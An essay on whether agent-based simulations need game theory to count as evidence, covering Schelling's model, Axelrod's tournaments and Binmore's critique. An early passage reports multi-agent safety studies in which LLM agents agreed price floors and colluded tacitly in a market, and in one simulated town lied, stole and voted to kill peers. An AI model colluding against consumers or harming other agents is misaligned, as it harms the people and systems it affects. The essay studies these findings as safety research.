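# Whether agent-based simulation needs game-theoretic foundations to count as evidence

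## Agent-based simulations, games and what counts as evidence

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which separately programmed or trained agents interact, and the modeller observes the outcome for the whole group. Social scientists have used such models for decades to study segregation, prices, epidemics and the spread of cooperation. Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, addresses much of the same subject matter with proofs instead of simulation runs. Since the 1990s, people in the two fields have disagreed about whether simulations can count as evidence without game theory. Some game theorists hold that a simulation shows little or nothing if the modeller doesn't know what game the agents are playing. Researchers who use simulations reply that many systems have no equilibrium anyone can calculate, and that theory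 is only one of several ways to check a model.

The agents in that older work were mostly a few lines of code each. The dispute now also bears on AI safety, because researchers have begun to run populations of LLM agents (large language models set up to take actions, often with memory, tools and an assigned role) and draw conclusions about safety from the results.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market in which three to eight agents, each seeking its own profit, all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (explained below), all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their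 rewards. Anthropic concluded that good coordination does not follow from smarter models or from aligning each model individually.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten LLM agents into a simulated town without specifying a formal game. The town had more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. They ran five versions of it for 15 days each, changing only the language models behind the agents. The town running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all ten agents and recorded no crimes, while the one running on Grok 4.1 Fast lost all ten within four days. The researchers argue that safety analysts should study the whole deployed system (agents, environment and feedback loops) rather than the model in isolation.

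A second version followed in September 2026 and reached the general press. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, discussed its findings alongside real-world worries about increasingly capable AI. Live Science asked in the headline of *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* whether the agents would do the same in the real world. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had already called for more open-ended simulations and for studies of how well such simulations match real deployments. Game theory might be necessary for closing the gap between simulation and deployment, or merely useful, or irrelevant.

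### A simulation small enough to describe whole

Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model is a convenient example. Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, calls it pioneering and notes that Schelling did his early experiments without a computer.

The agents are households of two colours on a chessboard with a few empty squares. If fewer than a third of a household's neighbours share its colour, it moves to an empty square where at least a third do. A run starts with the households placed at random, and unhappy households move one at a time until none wants to move. The modeller then measures a property of the whole board, such as the average share of same-colour neighbours, and repeats the run from many random starts in case one result was a fluke. The board typically ends up far more segregated than any household required. Other models elaborate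 on the same ingredients, which Epstein lists as agents who differ from one another, no central controller, a space in which "local" has a clear meaning, and simple rules that use only local information.

Some resting points are also hard to find by watching runs. Suppose the colours alternate like the squares of the chessboard, with a few well-spaced gaps in the interior. A household away from the gaps and edges has eight neighbours, and the four on the diagonals share its colour, which is comfortably more than the third it needs. Households at the edges and corners also reach their third, so nobody moves. This thoroughly mixed board is therefore a resting point too, but a random scatter will hardly ever lead to it, so someone who only watched runs would probably never learn that it exists. Listing the resting points would reveal it, but would not show how rarely households get there.

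### Payoffs, equilibrium and repetition

A game, in the technical sense, is a specification of players, the actions and information each has, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a Google Scholar search for the name in 2018 returned 49,600 results. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. With the usual payoffs (the row player's first):

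| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does: 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Both players would still prefer the 3 they each get when both cooperate.

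Repeating the game may not lead to cooperation if everyone knows when it ends. Suppose there are exactly 100 rounds. Both players defect in round 100 because no rounds follow it. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses this reasoning as the Chainstore Paradox.

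An indefinite horizon is different. Let the game continue after each round with probability δ, and let both players use a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

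Cooperation holds up if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which is to say

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Defecting gains a player 2 points in the current round and loses 2 points in each later round, so it stops being profitable once the players expect at least one more round on average.

The theory does not therefore predict cooperation, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any value of δ. More generally, the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes as equilibria of an indefinitely repeated game. With the payoffs above, that range covers roughly any possible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than 1. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) extends this result from payoffs to behaviour. It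 shows that even perfect equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium that excludes threats nobody would carry out, puts virtually no restrictions on what an observer will see over a finite portion of an infinitely repeated game. Every simulation run is finite, so a log of 200 rounds could contain almost any pattern and still be compatible with equilibrium play.

Predicting which of the many equilibria a population of agents will reach, the problem of equilibrium selection, requires some account of how behaviour changes over time. A common one is replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common. Suppose some agents play grim trigger, the rest always defect, and pairs meet at random. With δ = 0.9, two grim players expect 30 points each from a match and two defectors expect 10 each. When the types meet, the defector expects 14 and the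 grim player 9. If x is the share of grim players, they average 9 + 21x and the defectors 10 + 4x, so grim players do better once x exceeds 1/17, about 6 per cent. They take over if they start above that share and die out if they start below it. These two ranges of starting shares are basins of attraction, meaning sets of starting populations from which a process ends at a given equilibrium.

With δ = 0.6, the same calculation puts the dividing line at one half. Both values of δ clear the threshold for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but its basin of attraction is much smaller at 0.6. Adding a third strategy can move the line again, so the results of tournaments like those Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, which a simple reciprocating strategy won, depend heavily on which strategies are entered.

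Epstein writes that proving a configuration is a Nash equilibrium arguably explains why it persists but not how it was reached. The mixed chessboard is a fair example of this gap. Game theorists have tools for studying how equilibria are reached, such as replicator dynamics, so his objection applies more to an equilibrium proof alone than to game theory.

### What "needs game-theoretic foundations" could mean

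People who say that a simulation needs game-theoretic foundations may be asking for different things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

The weakest requirement is that the situation can be written as a game. This is easy for Anthropic's market, where the players are sellers, the actions are prices and the payoffs are profits. It is harder for *Emergence World*, because the code fixes the players and the actions but not the payoffs. Agents hold credits, lose energy, can die, cast votes, and have roles such as engineer or conflict mediator. To write a payoff table, someone would have to decide what each of these is worth to an agent.

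A stronger demand is that someone has worked out the equilibria and checked the runs against them. Anthropic's Prisoner's Dilemma result illustrates what this check would add. Anthropic classifies the result as conformity, because copies of one model tend to act alike. But if the agents knew which round was the last, two strangers reasoning as above would have defected too. If the game was likely enough to continue, cooperation may have been an equilibrium that the agents missed, which is much more interesting. Anthropic reports neither the payoffs nor how the game ended. The shared timing of the defections does look like conformity, but the incentives alone might explain why the agents defected.

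The strictest demand is that the agents optimise, each choosing its best reply to what the others do. Simulators dislike this demand most, with some justification. The agents in Epstein's account have limited information and computing power, and he hopes the method will separate individual rationality from equilibrium at the level of the whole society. The stronger demand is compatible with that. In the replicator example, nobody calculates anything, and the population still ends at a Nash equilibrium.

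One can therefore want the game written down and its equilibria worked out while rejecting the assumption that agents optimise. The equilibrium is then a benchmark, and a gap between it and the simulation runs is a finding about the agents. Evidence that people or language models are poor optimisers counts only against the strictest demand, that agents be modelled as optimisers.

### Evidence, verification and validation

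A result is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The further apart the two probabilities, the stronger the evidence. Some striking results are not evidence by this definition.

In *Emergence World*, the town that ran on Grok and the town that ran on GPT-5-mini both ended with no agents alive. Akkil and colleagues describe the Grok town as extremely violent. The GPT-5-mini town had little violence, but its agents did not coordinate. Agents in these worlds die when they run out of energy or when the others vote them out. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes, so they must have run out of energy. Zero survivors is thus about what one would expect from either a violent population or one that merely fails to coordinate. On its own, the count is hardly evidence for either over the other, though the log of crimes does distinguish them.

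Rasmusen's theorem is a problem here too. The hypothesis that agents are playing some equilibrium of a repeated game is consistent with nearly any finite log, so hardly any log can count as evidence for it. A researcher who wants evidence for a game-theoretic explanation has to commit to a narrower hypothesis, such as a particular equilibrium or a threshold at which behaviour ought to change.

The program must first be verified, which means checking that it implements the model correctly. Validation is checking that the model represents what it is meant to represent. Schelling's model would fail verification if a bug made households count empty squares as neighbours of their own colour. It would fail validation if real families move for jobs and schools and pay no attention to their neighbours, even if the code is correct.

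*Emergence World* contains a borderline case. The paper describes a town hall in which successful proposals change the simulated world. In the town with a mixture of models, the town hall marked a proposal to create a new agent called Lux as implemented, and the residents prepared a welcome, but Lux never appeared. Either the program failed to carry out a decision or the agents skipped a step that the design left to them. Determining which happened requires verification, and data from real deployments would not help.

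Validation is usually harder. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) regard it as the central methodological problem for simulations built on generative models, and suggest that the opacity and randomness of language models may make it worse. How much there is to validate depends on what the agents represent. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) is about LLM agents that stand in for people, so the modeller has to show that the model behaves like a person. In a safety study, the agent may be the product that companies will deploy, which makes this less of a concern. The modeller still has to validate the tasks, the incentives and the mix of other agents. Anthropic acknowledges this gap and expects agents in real-world use to vary more than its own did, since they will have different backgrounds and presumably will not all be Claudes.

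### Existence, mechanism and policy

How much checking a simulation needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. They may want to conclude that an outcome can happen (an existence claim), that a particular cause produces it (a mechanism claim), or that an intervention will change it in the real world (a policy claim).

One run of a verified program can establish an existence claim, at least about the simulated setting, often without game theory. But the claim that Anthropic's agents colluded without a direct channel does need game theory. Matching prices alone are not evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs also end up with matching prices when they undercut each other until nobody can go lower. Matching prices are a sign of collusion only if they are above the competitive level, and finding that level requires calculating an equilibrium.

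Claims about mechanisms need more evidence, because different rules can produce the same pattern. Epstein acknowledges that a set of rules that generates the pattern is a candidate explanation, and possibly a weak one. His example is a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how plants grow. To choose between candidates, a researcher has to vary one suspected cause at a time. Pierucci and colleagues did this with LLM agents that shared a news feed, manipulating the number of likes visible on each item and the item's position in the feed to find out which makes agents herd towards the same stories.

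A policy claim needs both the mechanism and the validation, and it holds only if the agents don't find a way round the intervention. In Anthropic's market, a regulator who saw only the runs with a private channel might have banned private channels. The runs without one suggest that the ban would have achieved little, because the agents could still watch the listings board and undercutting still offered them no lasting gain. Analysing the game under the new rule is one way to predict this. Pierucci and colleagues treat the design of interventions as a separate stage of research, followed by a comparison with data from deployed systems. They cite work on LLM agents in which prompts prohibiting collusion could fail when the agents had an incentive to collude, while external enforcement could reduce collusion.

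## Axelrod's tournaments and the case against simulation without theory

Around 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, held two computer tournaments to find out how best to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. People sent in programs, every program played every other, and Axelrod ranked them by average score. Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both times. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, so it won by doing fairly well against almost everyone.

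### The second tournament and its follow-up

*Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) reports 62 submissions to the second tournament. A program that moved at random brought the total to 63. All the entrants knew how the first tournament had gone. The payoffs were the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above. Under the rules, each match had a 0.00346 probability of ending after each move, which gives a median length of 200 moves.

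Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that Axelrod drew five match lengths beforehand and used the same five for every pair of programs, rather than ending each match at random. His report lists only four of the lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308 moves), but it also gives the average, from which Knight and colleagues infer that the fifth was 156.

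Axelrod then ran a follow-up in which the 63 programs formed a population. Programs that scored well in one generation became more common in the next, much as in replicator dynamics, but no new programs could appear. Tit for Tat was the most common at the end.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod attributed this success to four properties. Tit for Tat is nice, meaning it is never the first to defect. It retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and is clear enough for the other player to understand. He proposed it as a model for human cooperation in many settings, including the unofficial truces between British and German units in the trenches of the First World War.

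The game theorist Ken Binmore disputed nearly all of this in his 1998 review of Axelrod's later book, *The Complexity of Cooperation*. His complaint was partly about Tit for Tat and partly about method. He saw no point in running a complicated simulation to find some of a game's equilibria when one can often compute them directly.

### A ten-round example

The most radical criticism in Binmore's review comes from Nachbar's *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989). Axelrod's evolutionary follow-up used a finitely repeated game, since he had fixed the match lengths in advance. In every Nash equilibrium of such a game, both players defect throughout. Binmore writes that if the starting population had included every possible strategy, nobody would have needed a computer to know that the survivors would never cooperate.

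A ten-round match is long enough to show the problem. The table compares three programs: Tit for Tat, Always Defect, and one here called Late Defector, which plays Tit for Tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth regardless of what has happened. Each entry is the total score of the program on the left.

| | Against Tit for Tat | Against Always Defect | Against Late Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
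| **Tit for Tat** | 30 | 9 | 27 |
| **Always Defect** | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| **Late Defector** | 32 | 9 | 28 |

Without Late Defector, the other four scores are the same as in the earlier example of grim trigger with δ = 0.9, so Tit for Tat likewise grows once it exceeds 1/17 of the population. A modeller who entered only the two remaining programs and started them in equal numbers would see cooperation take over every time.

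Late Defector undermines this. It scores 32 against Tit for Tat, where Tit for Tat itself would score 30. Against another Late Defector it scores 28, where Tit for Tat would score 27. The two do equally badly against Always Defect. So Late Defector has a higher average score than Tit for Tat in any population that isn't made up entirely of Always Defect.

With these three programs and a reasonable number of cooperators at the start, the population ends up as all Late Defectors, who cooperate for nine rounds out of ten. But this result lasts only because nobody entered a program that defects in the last two rounds. Such a program would score 30 against a Late Defector, compared with the 28 that Late Defectors get from each other, and 26 against its own kind, where a Late Defector would get 25. A program that starts defecting one round earlier has the same advantage over that one, and so on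 back to a program that defects from round one. That program is Always Defect, and when everybody plays it, everybody scores 10.

A modeller with bug-free code could therefore report full cooperation, 90 per cent cooperation or none, depending on which programs were in the starting population.

Nachbar says cooperation did so well in Axelrod's runs because restricting the game to the submitted programs changed its equilibria. The restricted game had a continuum of equilibria with full cooperation and none with full defection. The continuum exists because programs that are never the first to defect all score the same against each other, so many different mixtures of them can persist. When Nachbar ran new simulations that kept the equilibrium structure of the finite game, cooperation eventually died out. Partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first, though, and someone who stopped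 the run too early might well have taken it for the final result.

This does less damage to Axelrod's conclusions than one might expect. Binmore agrees that Axelrod ran the wrong game by accident, but adds that this doesn't necessarily invalidate the conclusions, because none of the 63 programs tried to exploit the end of a match. The entrants did not know when a match would end. Someone who knew Axelrod's list of match lengths could have exploited it, since any match still going after move 156 was certain to stop at 308. Defecting on move 308 would have earned 2 extra points against Tit for Tat, on top of the 2,265 that each of two cooperating programs collects over all five matches, a real advantage but one that would take a very long time to matter.

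Binmore also reports that Bruce Linster reran the follow-up with an infinitely repeated game and got results close to Axelrod's. In this case, theory exposed a mistake about which game the programs were playing, but correcting it changed the results little.

### How much Tit for Tat won

According to Binmore, a mixture of programs survived in Linster's replication, and Tit for Tat made up only a little more than 1/6 of it. This contradicts popular accounts, which often say that only Tit for Tat survived.

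Binmore uses theory to assess this plurality. The 63 programs and their scores against each other form a 63-by-63 game, and the follow-up can converge only on one of that game's many Nash equilibria, depending on the programs' starting shares. Axelrod tried six starting points, and Tit for Tat ended up the most common program from five of them. Linster explored the starting points systematically and found that this happened from only about a quarter of them.

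These two figures are hard to reconcile if Axelrod's starting points were typical. If Tit for Tat comes first from a quarter of all starting points, it would win from at least five of six randomly chosen ones only about once in 200 tries. But a quarter is still far more than the 1/63 that each program would get if all were equally good. I think Linster's result shows that Tit for Tat was a strong entry rather than the natural endpoint of evolution.

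The choice of programs matters as much as the starting shares. Linster also began with all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can play. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Linster writes in *Evolutionary stability in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that such machines are appealing because they represent players of limited rationality and let a researcher measure a strategy's complexity. Binmore reports that, from a wide variety of starting points, grim trigger (he calls it GRIM) ended up with more than half the population. GRIM never forgives, so forgiveness can't be a general requirement for success.

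GRIM can get ahead of Tit for Tat by playing one of the 26 machines, which defects in the first round and cooperates forever after, whatever the other player does. Tit for Tat defects once in response, then cooperates and earns 3 points a round. GRIM defects for the rest of the match and earns 5 a round. Few people would enter such a machine in a tournament, but any complete list of two-state strategies includes it.

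Knight and colleagues have since recovered the surviving Fortran code for the 63 programs and rerun the tournament 25,000 times with the five original match lengths. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen won about 31 per cent. Tit for Tat was therefore the most likely winner of Axelrod's tournament, but Borufsen's program could easily have won with different random numbers.

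Knight and colleagues also found a bug in Danny Champion's program, which was second in the original ranking. The program counted the opponent's cooperative moves but didn't reset the count between matches. With the bug fixed, it came 12th. They can't tell whether the bug affected the results Axelrod published, because it would have had no effect if he ran each match separately. This is a failure of verification, which game theory would not have revealed.

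Programs from a library of 209 later strategies were added to test how other entrants would have changed the results. When they were added one at a time, Tit for Tat still won about 85 per cent of the tournaments. When all 209 were added at once, machine-trained programs took most of the top places, and the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Borufsen's program also finished ahead of Tit for Tat, in 10th place, when each move had a 1 per cent chance of being flipped by mistake.

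The original field suited Tit for Tat unusually well. Programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves on average, and many entrants knew who had won the first tournament and had designed their programs to cooperate with something like Tit for Tat. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) addresses the theory. Both Tit for Tat and Always Defect are equilibria of the repeated game, and other strategies have won in later studies.

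### Longer runs and meaner programs

In the follow-up, evolution could select only among the 63 programs. In 1987 Axelrod removed this limit with a genetic algorithm, a procedure that copies successful strategies into the next generation while mutating and recombining them. In 11 of his 40 runs, each 50 generations long, "mean" programs, which are willing to defect first, were thriving at the end.

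Axelrod argued that mean programs would succeed only temporarily, because they depend on exploiting other programs and would fade once they had eliminated them. The argument works for Always Defect. In a population with many unconditional cooperators, Always Defect does well at first but loses to Tit for Tat once the cooperators are gone.

Daniel Probst's simulations, as Binmore describes them, contradicted this. Probst ran very many simulations for very long periods and put no binding limit on how complex the strategies could become. Tit for Tat and similar programs succeeded only temporarily, and mean programs won in the long run.

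The simplest program of the winning type is TAT-FOR-TIT. It starts by defecting and switches between defecting and cooperating each time the opponent defects. Against an unconditional cooperator it defects forever and earns 5 a round. Two copies both defect in round one and cooperate from then on, so the program can survive without opponents to exploit.

In a long match, Tit for Tat and TAT-FOR-TIT get stuck in a three-round cycle in which each earns 5, 1 and 0 in some order, an average of 2 per round. Each averages about 3 against its own kind. In a population containing only these two programs, whichever starts with more than half takes over. If a tenth of the population are unconditional cooperators, TAT-FOR-TIT outscores Tit for Tat once it makes up more than 35 per cent of the population. A steady supply of unconditional cooperators therefore helps the mean program, TAT-FOR-TIT, and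 Binmore makes such a supply a condition of his claim that evolution need not produce nice programs.

"Mean" is slightly misleading here, because a population of TAT-FOR-TIT players cooperates in every round but the first. Probst's runs are evidence against Axelrod's claim that evolution favours programs that are never the first to defect, but they do little to weaken the claim that cooperation can evolve.

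Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu later answered similar results from biologists by adding TAT-FOR-TIT and three other strategies to the original 63, and found that the added strategies didn't take over. Binmore was unimpressed, because this showed only that the population had started in Tit for Tat's basin of attraction, and the other basin still existed.

Ordinary replication would not have settled this. Axelrod (2003), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, reports that he and two colleagues rebuilt eight well-known simulations, including his 1987 model, and reproduced the main relationships in all of them. But a faithful copy of a 50-generation model can only confirm what happens in the first 50 generations.

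### The Norms Game

Binmore's other target was a model of social norms that Axelrod published in 1986. Twenty agents each get chances to defect. When one defects, it gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. An agent's boldness determines how much risk of being seen it will accept, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. When an agent punishes a defector, the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After every four rounds, the more successful agents leave more offspring, with occasional mutations.

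Punishing others lowers an agent's own payoff, so agents tend to stop doing it and the norm collapses. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod suggested metanorms as a possible remedy, where agents also punish those who see a defection and don't punish it. He did five runs of 100 generations, and the norm held in all five.

Binmore responded by looking at a related game that theorists already understood. In the Ultimatum Game, Adam proposes how to divide 100 dollars and Eve accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. If Eve cares only about money, she should accept a single cent, but in experiments people refuse offers of less than a third about half the time. Any division can be a Nash equilibrium, so the interesting problem is again equilibrium selection.

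Binmore, John Gale and Larry Samuelson began with a simplified version of the Ultimatum Game. Adam can offer an equal split of 4 dollars or keep 3 and offer Eve 1, and Eve always accepts the equal split. If a share y of Eves would accept the unequal offer, Adam expects 3y dollars from making it and 2 dollars from the equal split, so the unequal offer earns him more only if y is above 2/3.

An Eve who would accept the unequal offer gains 1 dollar over an Eve who would refuse it, but only when an Adam makes that offer. If one Adam in a million is greedy, her average advantage is a millionth of a dollar per meeting. Selection among Eves then almost stops, and a very small disturbance can decide whether y ever reaches 2/3. This helps explain why Binmore warns against relying on a few runs. He and his colleagues ran half a million simulations of the full game, and found that ten decimal places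 weren't enough and they needed fifteen.

Axelrod met the same kind of problem when he and his colleagues rebuilt the eight models. They traced one discrepancy to whether the computer treated 9/3 as exactly equal to 2 + 1.

Seven years after Binmore's review, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) gave the norms model the testing he had asked for. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, they rebuilt it and did 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. They confirmed Axelrod's conclusion that the norm collapses without metanorms. With metanorms, they found, as Axelrod had, that the norm was in place after 100 generations in almost every run, but it usually collapsed as the runs went on.

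Their explanation starts with a norm that is already established. When agents are timid, the only remaining defections are ones that few agents are likely to see. An agent who sees one and ignores it runs little risk of punishment, because few others are likely to have seen it. Vengefulness is then no longer an advantage and drifts downwards, boldness becomes advantageous again, and the norm collapses.

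This led them to derive an odd prediction from a simplified mathematical version of the model. Raising the reward for defection should *strengthen* the norm, because more defections would be seen and agents who ignored them would get caught. When they raised the reward from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs. Probably no one would have tried this experiment without the mathematics.

Galan and Izquierdo argue that the long run matters, even though no society keeps the same rules for a million generations, because a short run can show only that metanorms delay a collapse, whereas Axelrod claimed that they prevent defection. The norm could also collapse quickly. It did so when they divided the costs of punishing non-punishers by ten, which they considered more realistic, and changing the rule by which successful agents reproduce could have the same effect. They stress that they aren't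 criticizing Axelrod, who had nothing like the necessary computing power in 1986.

### What Binmore concluded, and how far the case supports him

Binmore accepts that Axelrod's simulations may suggest conjectures worth exploring, but says they have "only rhetorical value" as evidence for Axelrod's ideas. In his view, the only scientific way to evaluate those conjectures is to run properly controlled robustness tests, designed with a knowledge of the underlying theory. His own half a million runs were tests of this kind.

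Binmore also credits Axelrod with changing game theory for the better, even though he thinks the simulation proved very little about Tit for Tat. Game theorists had known since the early 1950s, from the folk theorem, that cooperation can be an equilibrium of an indefinitely repeated game, so Axelrod rediscovered this. But Axelrod drew their attention to evolution as a way of selecting among equilibria, and by 1998 this was the standard approach to the problem.

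Axelrod answers some of the criticism in later essays. In *Agent-based Modeling as a Bridge Between Disciplines*, Axelrod (2006) says that he knew the argument for defecting throughout a game of known length but doubted that real people would reason that way or expect others to. He sent entrants in the first tournament a textbook passage explaining the argument. That tournament had exactly 200 rounds, yet nobody submitted Always Defect. Axelrod's account casts doubt on Binmore's remark that he knew no game theory at the time.

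Other research gives Axelrod some support. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reviewed experiments with people and found that the details of the game affect how much they cooperate at the start, which wouldn't happen if everyone reasoned backwards from the last round. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible in equilibrium if players depart even very slightly from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Theory therefore supports Axelrod in the second tournament, at least as the entrants experienced it.

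Axelrod also points out that he proved theorems in 1981 about when reciprocity can get started in a population and resist invaders, so he had not ignored theory altogether. He concedes that when players make mistakes, he would now add some generosity or contrition to strict reciprocity. He argues more generally, in the 2003 essay, that simulation is often the only practical way to study agents who adapt instead of optimising.

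Critics used game theory to find errors in an influential set of simulations, and could have found some of them with little work. Nachbar's objection needed only the textbook argument about the last round. Binmore makes the much stronger general claim that without the theory, one has *no* way of assessing a simulation's reliability. But people found several of the problems by running the programs for longer or from more starting points. In 2003, Axelrod himself advised researchers to do several dozen runs with different random numbers and to vary the parameters systematically, and a researcher could follow that advice without knowing any game theory.

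Axelrod's models were also easy to analyze with theory. The payoffs were explicit, and the follow-up to the tournament could be reduced to a single table with 63 rows and 63 columns. Binmore's complaint that simulators could have computed the equilibria directly is much weaker when nobody can write down such a table.

Even in a small model, the theory has to fit the process. Binmore says that a theorist can sometimes tell at once that a simulation is wrong, because it has converged on something that isn't an equilibrium of the underlying game. That test works well for replicator dynamics in a large population, but it would reject a correct result in the metanorms model. Galan and Izquierdo point out that the model's stable state in which the norm holds is not a Nash equilibrium. Selection among the 20 agents depends on how each does relative to the rest, so an agent can gain an advantage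 by giving up 2 points to make a rival lose 9.

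## Arguments that simulations can do without game theory

Binmore made his case on small models with explicit payoffs, where game theory was quick to apply. People who defend simulation usually have in mind models with many agents who differ from one another, see only their neighbours and follow rules of thumb. None of their arguments quite shows that such models can do without game theory, but some limit what a game theorist can ask for.

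### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." On this view, to explain a norm or a price, a modeller must place agents in an environment, give them simple local rules and get the pattern to form. Many proofs in mathematical economics fail this test. They show that an equilibrium exists by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that none does, but they give no procedure for reaching it.

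Under the motto, a model must generate a pattern to explain it, but rules that generate the pattern are still only a candidate explanation. Suppose the households on Schelling's board don't care about colour, but an estate agent shows each of them only the empty squares next to its own colour. The board would still segregate. This model and Schelling's call for different remedies, but nobody could tell from the final board which one had produced it. Epstein would decide between them with evidence about individuals, perhaps from a psychology laboratory. He adds that most of the social sciences would be lucky to have several competing models that work.

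Marks (2012), in *Analysis and synthesis*, treats a model A as a long list of assumptions, a₁ to aₙ, which includes its equations, parameters and starting conditions. If A produces behaviour B, then A is sufficient for B. To show that a feature is *necessary* for B, the modeller would have to know every model that produces B and find the feature in all of them. A failed run doesn't help much either, because it rules out the combination of assumptions without identifying the faulty one.

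Marks allows an exception when few models are possible. Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA with a physical simulation made of metal rods and brass atoms. Other people's experiments had already ruled out so many structures that the two could recognise the right one when they built it. Social simulations are rarely so constrained. A model with thirty yes-or-no design choices has more than a billion versions, and at one second per run, trying each once would take 34 years.

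Game theorists can sometimes prove that a condition is necessary for an outcome without searching through strategies. Suppose that nothing one player does in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma affects the other's later moves. The first player then earns more by defecting in every round, whatever those moves are. So a player cooperates in a Nash equilibrium only if the other player would respond to a defection. This argument covers infinitely many strategies, including those that nobody has thought of entering in a tournament.

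It covers only Nash equilibria, though. Suppose a large grid has a block of agents who always cooperate next to a block who always defect, with a straight border between them. Each agent plays one round against each of its four neighbours, with the payoffs used above, and then copies whichever of itself and those neighbours scored highest. A cooperator on the border scores 9, from three cooperating neighbours. A defector on the border scores 8, which is 5 from the cooperator opposite and 1 from each of three defectors. Cooperators further back score 12. The cooperators on the border therefore keep cooperating, the defectors opposite copy them, and cooperation advances by one row per generation, although no agent retaliates.

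But a lone defector inside the cooperating block scores 20, and its neighbours copy it. How much cooperation survives on the whole grid depends on the shapes of the blocks, and running the model is the obvious way to find out.

Marks reports Yaneer Bar-Yam's remark that necessity is well defined only within a class of models, and the grid supports this. Some response to defection is necessary among players who choose best replies, but not among agents who copy successful neighbours. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the simulation. Marks points out that sufficient conditions are enough for prediction, and that an engineer with several solutions to a hard problem is simply lucky. But sufficient conditions are not enough to identify the cause of a pattern, because other conditions might also produce it.

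Epstein doesn't aim his motto at game theory as a whole. He says general equilibrium theory, the standard mathematical account of how prices balance supply and demand, has some explanatory power even though it isn't generative, because it addresses different questions. He also allows that a 1962 pencil-and-paper model of trade out of equilibrium might count as generative. By that standard, replicator dynamics has a good claim to count too.

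### Proofs about one run at a time

Axelrod calls simulation a third way of doing science. Like deduction, it starts from explicit assumptions, but it produces data instead of theorems, and the researcher then looks for patterns in the data, as in induction. Epstein instead argues that each run is itself a deduction, because every computation has a corresponding proof in formal logic. This includes runs with random elements, because computers generate their random numbers by fixed rules. Epstein suggests that one could describe a batch of such runs as a distribution of theorems.

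A simulation run proves what happens from one starting point, with one set of parameters and one sequence of random numbers, so a thousand runs prove a thousand very narrow theorems. Simulators who say that their runs are as rigorous as proofs are right, but Binmore and Marks object that the runs lack generality.

This may be part of why economists have been slow to take up simulation. In *Computing the Perfect Model*, Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) observe that economists compute a great deal but do very little true simulation. By computation they mean working out the consequences of an existing mathematical model, whereas they compare true simulation to an experiment.

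Axelrod thinks rational-choice models, which assume that people choose whatever best serves their aims, are popular because they often allow deduction, not because scholars think them realistic. Deduction is often impossible when agents adapt. Johnson (1998), in *Rational Actors Versus Adaptive Agents*, objects that if deduction were the whole attraction, any other theory that allowed it would do just as well. He thinks scholars are drawn to the models because they allow *interesting* deductions, above all about how behaviour changes when conditions change.

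The norms model from the previous section is awkward for both of them. Its agents adapt rather than optimise, yet Galan and Izquierdo deduced from a simplified version that a larger reward for defecting would strengthen the norm. This is the sort of deduction Johnson values, and it didn't require rational agents.

### Games without a usable equilibrium

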